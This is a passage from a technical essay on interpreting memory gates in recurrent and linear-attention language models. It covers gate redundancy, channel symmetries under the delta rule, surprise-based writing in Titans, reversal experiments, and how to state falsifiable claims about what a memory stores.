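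Other parts of a network can also do what a gate does. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, removed the per-token write strength from a language model's memory. Perplexity was 16.12 without it and 16.23 with it (lower is better). They had predicted that this gate would be redundant because the learned values can include the same scaling.

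A memory can forget without a forget gate. The original form of linear attention only adds to its state, but it divides each read by the sum of the matches between the query and all the stored keys. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) shows that this division acts as a gate. If a query matches three old items and one new item equally, the read is their average, so adding the new item multiplies the old items' contribution by 3/4. If the query matches the new item three times as strongly as all the old ones combined, the factor is 1/4. The retention factor in the state's equation is always 1, but the effective retention at each step depends on the query.

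LSTMs are less ambiguous because their equations fix the scale of the cell. An LSTM applies tanh to the cell's content before the output gate, and tanh is nonlinear, so doubling the content doesn't double the result (tanh of 0.5 is 0.46, and tanh of 1 is 0.76). No single rescaling of the output gate can compensate for this at every value of the content.

The ambiguity in linear memories affects experiments as well as recordings. Fixing the retention factors at 1 in the two memories from the table changes the effective weights to 1 and 1 in the first but leaves them at 0.5 and 1 in the second. Two networks with identical behaviour can thus respond differently to the same intervention. Copying only the retention factors from one run to another has a similar weakness. Copying the retention factors, write strengths and read scales together avoids it, because their product is the same in every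 version.

A recorded retention factor is a value the network actually uses in its computation, and a trained network can't switch to another version unless its weights can produce the matching gate values. But comparing raw retention factors between two networks can mislead, because one network may use its writes to get the same effect that the other gets from decay.

### Which channels have a fixed meaning

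An interpreter might look for a single key channel that stores places or names. Suppose a memory stores the value 3 for John under the key (1, 0) and the value 5 for Mary under the key (0, 1). The first row of the state holds 3 and the second holds 5, so the first channel seems to belong to John.

If Mary's key changes to (1, 1) and John's query changes from (1, 0) to (1, −1), the first row holds 3 + 5 = 8 and the second still holds 5. John's query returns 8 − 5 = 3, and Mary's query, still (0, 1), returns 5. The answers are the same as before, but the first row now holds the sum of John's and Mary's values.

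This works because a read depends only on the match between key and query. If an invertible matrix $A$ transforms every key, the matching transformation of the queries cancels it:

$$k' = Ak, \qquad q' = A^{-\top}q, \qquad k'^{\top}q' = k^{\top}q$$

*Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives the same result for ordinary attention. The result also holds for linear attention with one retention factor per head, because decay then shrinks every channel equally, whether or not the channels have been mixed.

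When each channel has its own retention factor, mixing channels usually changes the outputs. Suppose the first channel keeps 0.9 of its content, the second keeps 0.5, and a mixed channel stores their sum. If the two channels hold 3 and 5, the mixed channel holds 8, which must become 0.9 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.2 after one step. If they hold 8 and 0, the mixed channel also holds 8, but it must become 7.2. No single retention factor can turn 8 into both values. An interpreter can still swap or rescale channels, or mix channels whose gates always agree, without changing the outputs.

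The delta rule limits the freedom in another way. Each write first reads what the memory returns for the new key, so the outputs depend on the match between keys. In the example, Mary's new key overlaps with John's, so the memory already returns 3 for it. At full strength, the delta rule would write only the difference, 5 − 3 = 2, and Mary's query would then return 2 instead of 5. With keys of length 1, only rotations and reflections preserve all these matches. Both restrictions apply to Kimi Delta Attention, which uses the delta rule and a gate for each channel.

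| Type of memory | Changes to the keys that leave the outputs alone | What an interpreter can study |
|---|---|---|
| One gate per head | Any invertible mixing | Matches between keys and queries |
| One gate per head, delta rule | Rotations and reflections | Angles between keys as well |
| One gate per channel | Reordering and rescaling | Single channels, apart from their scale |
| One gate per channel, delta rule | Reordering and changes of sign | Single channels, apart from their sign |

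(The last two rows assume that the gates of different channels don't always agree.)

Each LSTM unit has its own gates and its own tanh, so the equations don't allow units to be mixed freely. Lakretz and colleagues could therefore sensibly disable one unit at a time. Disabling one channel of a head whose channels share a single gate is harder to interpret, because an equivalent network could spread the same content over every channel.

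Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, state the general principle that if two sets of parameters compute the same function but give a quantity different values, that quantity belongs to the parameters rather than to the function. One of their examples is KeyDiff, which discards a Transformer's stored tokens according to the angles between their keys. Changing Mary's key from (0, 1) to (1, 1) reduces its angle with John's from 90° to 45°, so two equivalent networks with ordinary attention could discard different tokens.

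Yao and colleagues accept the objection that an interpreter wants to understand the particular network that training produced. But they argue that a finding about one set of parameters needs to recur across training runs before anyone attributes it to something more general. A researcher may say that channel 12 in a given file of weights stores places, but can't yet say that this type of memory learns a place channel.

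Trained layers also have less freedom than the memory equations suggest. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that in a Transformer, rotating keys and queries to encode position and sharing keys between heads both restrict the possible changes, though neither rules them all out. Many linear-attention layers apply a convolution and a nonlinear function to each channel of the keys and queries, which can make particular channels special even when the memory itself does not.

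### What information reaches a gate

An LSTM gate receives the current input and the network's previous output, and in versions with "peephole" connections also the content of its own cell. In current recurrent layers, the forget and input gates usually depend on the current input alone, according to *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025). This makes them faster to compute, because a gate that depends on the state has to wait for the previous step, whereas a program can compute input-only gates for many tokens at once. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M2RNN*, kept their forget gate independent of the state for this reason, even though the rest of their memory has to run one step at a time.

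A gate computed only from the layer's current input can't depend on how full the memory is or whether an item is already stored there. The equations establish this without an experiment, since the same input vector produces the same gate value whether the memory is empty or full. The delta rule takes stored content into account through the correction it writes, so an interpreter who looks for that sensitivity in the gate values will miss it.

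Higher layers receive more information about earlier text, because their input already includes what lower layers read from their memories. In the John and Mary test, a first-layer gate at "playground" receives almost the same input whichever person the opening names, but a tenth-layer gate may receive a vector that includes the announced name. This fits Park and Yang's finding that the first layer of a small RWKV-7 stored the announced key and later layers used it.

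As in the football example, no gate in any layer can respond to a question that comes later, so an item's relevance at the time of writing can only be a prediction. If $\Delta_i(q)$ is the amount by which storing item $i$ would reduce the error on question $q$, the item's expected usefulness is

$$R_i = \sum_q P(q \mid x_1,\dots,x_i)\,\Delta_i(q)$$

where $P$ is the probability of each question given the text so far. Suppose a memory has room for one location, and the question concerns John in 70% of stories and Mary in 30%. If the two errors are equally costly, the best policy is always to store John's location. In three stories out of ten, the memory will have discarded exactly the fact it needed, and the gates will still have worked as well as they could. If an error about Mary costs three times as much, her location has an expected usefulness of 0.9 against John's 0.7, and the best policy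 reverses.

When the question comes after the text, a write made while reading the text can't depend on the question. An interpreter has to judge that write by what the text had revealed so far. A network can use the question to decide what to store from the text only if it reads the text again after the question.

### Surprise in Titans

Some newer memories estimate what is worth storing from how badly they predicted it. The best known is Titans, from Google Research, which Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, describe as learning to memorise while it runs. Its memory $M$ is a small neural network, and storing an item means changing that network's weights. For each token, the layer computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, checks how far the memory's output for the key is from the value, and adjusts the memory to reduce the error:

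$$U_t = \eta_t\,U_{t-1} - \theta_t\,\nabla\lVert M_{t-1}(k_t)-v_t\rVert^2, \qquad M_t = (1-\delta_t)\,M_{t-1} + U_t$$

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient $\nabla$ "surprise". It is zero when the memory already returns the right value and grows with the error. The gate $\theta_t$ sets the write strength, $\eta_t$ sets how much of the previous update carries over (the momentum), and $\delta_t$ sets the decay. All three depend on the current token. The retention factor is $1-\delta_t$, so a decay gate of 1 clears the memory. With a one-layer memory and no momentum, the update is essentially the delta rule with decay.

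Momentum by itself strengthens a surprising item in memory rather than the items that follow it, although its purpose is to keep those later items even when they aren't surprising in themselves. Suppose a one-layer memory is empty, the write strength $\theta$ is 0.25 and the momentum coefficient $\eta$ is 0.5. John's value of 4 arrives, the gradient is −8, and the memory stores 2. The next token has an unrelated key, and the memory already returns the right value for it, so its gradient is zero. Momentum then adds half the previous update, which raises John's stored value to 3 and stores nothing about the new token. Later tokens can still benefit if the network learns to raise their write strength.

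*Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) comes close to equating surprise with importance. It compares a large gradient to the model announcing, "This is unexpected and important!", and gives the example of a picture of a banana peel in the middle of a financial report. But the picture could be there by mistake, and then it would be useless even though it was unexpected.

Random noise shows most clearly that the size of a write doesn't measure how useful the stored content will be later. Suppose each write corrects half of the remaining error. If a text states a password ten times, the writes have sizes 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, for a total of 0.999. Ten unrelated random strings, each with its own key, receive 0.5 each, for a total of 5. The noise receives five times as much writing, although it is never needed again. The password is almost fully stored, but decay weakens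 it at the same rate as the noise. A human reader would take the repetition as a sign to remember the password, but in this memory it makes each later write smaller.

Defenders of the design can reasonably reply that the gates and the projections that produce keys and values are all trained to improve predictions. A network could learn a low write strength for strings that look random, or give all such strings nearly the same key and value, so that they stop being surprising. In one version of Titans, attention processes each segment before the memory does, so the gates can also depend on the surrounding text. Surprise would then be only a starting signal, which the learned gates and projections would turn into something closer to relevance.

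Whether training does this is an empirical question that the published tests don't settle. Removing decay from the memory raised perplexity from 27.01 to 29.04 and lowered accuracy on a long-context test from 92.7% to 85.6%. Removing momentum had a similar effect. But no test replaced error-driven writing with writing that ignores the error, so we don't know how much surprise itself contributes. On the hardest test of finding a planted item, the Titans memory scored 80.6% at 16,000 tokens, while DeltaNet and an older test-time-training memory both scored zero. Those two also write according to their errors, so surprise can't explain the gap. A planted item is also usually both out of place and needed, so such tests can't separate the effect of surprise from that of relevance.

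The Google researchers also built YAAD, a variant that reacts less to outliers because it limits the effect of large errors. This helps when the outlier is a single typo in a large document, but hurts when it is something worth remembering, such as a password.

### Independent tests

*Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) is a small-scale reimplementation of Titans, made because the original code was not available and the description left several choices open. In a film-recommendation task, adding the memory to attention raised the ranking score from 0.342 to 0.437, but an established model scored 0.445. In filling in missing words, the memory raised accuracy from 5.2% to 5.5%, but an ordinary Transformer scored 5.6%.

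They also froze the rest of a trained network and let only the memory continue to learn from new text. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place. They suggested that the frozen layers may produce keys and values that no longer suit the changing memory. The models were small and had low scores, so we can infer little from the results about the limits of a large Titans model. But the results do support the view that the memory depends on controls trained along with it, and that reducing its own prediction errors is not enough.

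Liu and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about whether memories of this family work by learning to return a value for each key. If they do, training them to do the opposite should ruin them. To test this, the researchers reversed the direction of every memory update in LaCT and ViTTT, two designs that also update a small network as they run, and retrained the models from scratch.

| Version | Language model, perplexity (lower is better) | Generating new views of a scene, quality (higher is better) | Classifying images, accuracy |
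|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Updates reversed | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Queries replaced by keys | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Liu and colleagues found that reversing a memory's updates had little effect, while giving a trained memory extra update steps made it fit its key-value pairs better but made the model's outputs worse. They concluded that these layers don't store and retrieve in the way their designers describe. They proved that a broad class of such memories, including ones with several layers and momentum, can be rewritten as a form of linear attention. In that form, reversing the updates only changes the sign of the values, which the rest of the network can learn to undo.

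They expect the results to extend to Titans but did not test this. The rewriting probably does extend, because it needs only a linear last layer, but the result of the reversal experiment may not. LaCT and ViTTT reward the memory for outputs that point in the same direction as the value, so the size of the error doesn't directly scale the write, whereas in Titans it does. With a squared error, a reversed update amplifies whatever the memory already holds for a key. At a write strength of 0.25, each repetition of the key would multiply the old content by 1.5, and changing the sign of the values can't undo that.

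The three tasks also didn't require the models to return a particular stored item. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that ordinary text rarely rewards recall, so a memory trained on it may not need to work as a store. The result is still a strong reason to be wary of names, because an update rule that its designers called memorisation worked equally well in reverse.

### What readable controls leave unexplained

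Even a complete and unambiguous record of the gates would not show what a memory holds. Suppose a neural Turing machine copies a list of random bit vectors, but each cell records only the positions where an item differs from the one before it. The machine recovers the third item by combining the third cell with the second item, which it has just output. Its read and write weightings form the same two diagonal lines as in ordinary copying, yet the third cell on its own contains no information about the third item.

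The controls of one memory also don't show what the network stores elsewhere. The Differentiable Working Memory had five hidden units, which left little room to store information outside its memory, but a current language model has dozens of recurrent states and often attention layers with their own keys and values. If the network still answers correctly after an experimenter clears one memory, the information reached the output another way. A wrong answer shows that the network needed something in that memory, but it may have been a flag that another part uses to locate the information.

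Small networks are an uncertain guide to large ones. A strategy that the tiny Differentiable Working Memory uses on random eight-bit items may have no counterpart in a language model the size of Kimi K3. The small network may not always be easier to interpret, either. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had drawn overly pessimistic conclusions from an early image classifier. He found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but 99% to 100% were interpretable in the last layer of a network with the same size and training data and an improved architecture. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and it concerns neurons rather than recurrent states, whose channels may have no fixed meaning.

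Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that attribution, probing and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The same could happen with a memory. If an untrained network passed each item through random weights before storing it, the stored vectors would form one cluster per item, because equal inputs give equal vectors. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy would show how much of the pattern comes from training.

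Fully explaining a gate may also require explaining much of the network, because a gate in the twentieth layer depends on a vector that the nineteen layers before it helped compute. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned away from its long-term goal of fully understanding a model's mechanisms by breaking them into components. A complete account has proven difficult, and the team now prefers work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neither decision shows that a full explanation is impossible, but researchers who study memory gates can't count on having one.

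### A claim that someone could check

A researcher can still establish something useful about a memory without explaining the whole network. "The memory keeps information based on its relevance" is too broad to test, because it doesn't specify the network, the inputs or the alternatives. A narrower claim about the John and Mary test might read as follows, with invented numbers:

*In five training runs of this model, on stories too long for the memory to hold, naming John in the opening raises the average effective weight of his sentence from 0.1 to 0.6. Copying all the gate values from those runs into runs that name Mary accounts for 70% of the difference in recall.*

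Each part of this claim excludes a particular mistake, and each could turn out to be false.

| Part of the claim | Mistake it guards against | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective weight, not retention factor | Reading meaning into one of many equivalent gate values | The gates differ but the effective weights don't |
| Same story, different announcement | Confusing relevance with recency, type, novelty or position | The weight rises equally when the opening names Mary |
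| All gate values copied together | Crediting decay with the work of the write strength | Recall stays the same after copying |
| Five training runs | Mistaking one network's solution for a property of the design | The effect appears in only one run |

The researcher would also have to say which other routes from the story to the answer were blocked, and whether an untrained copy shows the same pattern. For a delta-rule memory, the researcher would have to say how they divided the effect of an overwrite between the old item and the new one, because the effective weight depends on that division.

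Yao and colleagues suggest ranking such claims by how many of the changes that preserve the network's outputs also leave the claim true. "Channel 12 holds John's location" can become false when the channels are mixed. "A linear decoder can recover John's location from the state" remains true under any invertible mixing, because the decoder's weights can change to match. "Replacing John's location in the state changes the answer to the new location" also remains true, provided that the experimenter transforms the replacement along with the state. This last claim also implies that the network uses what it stored.
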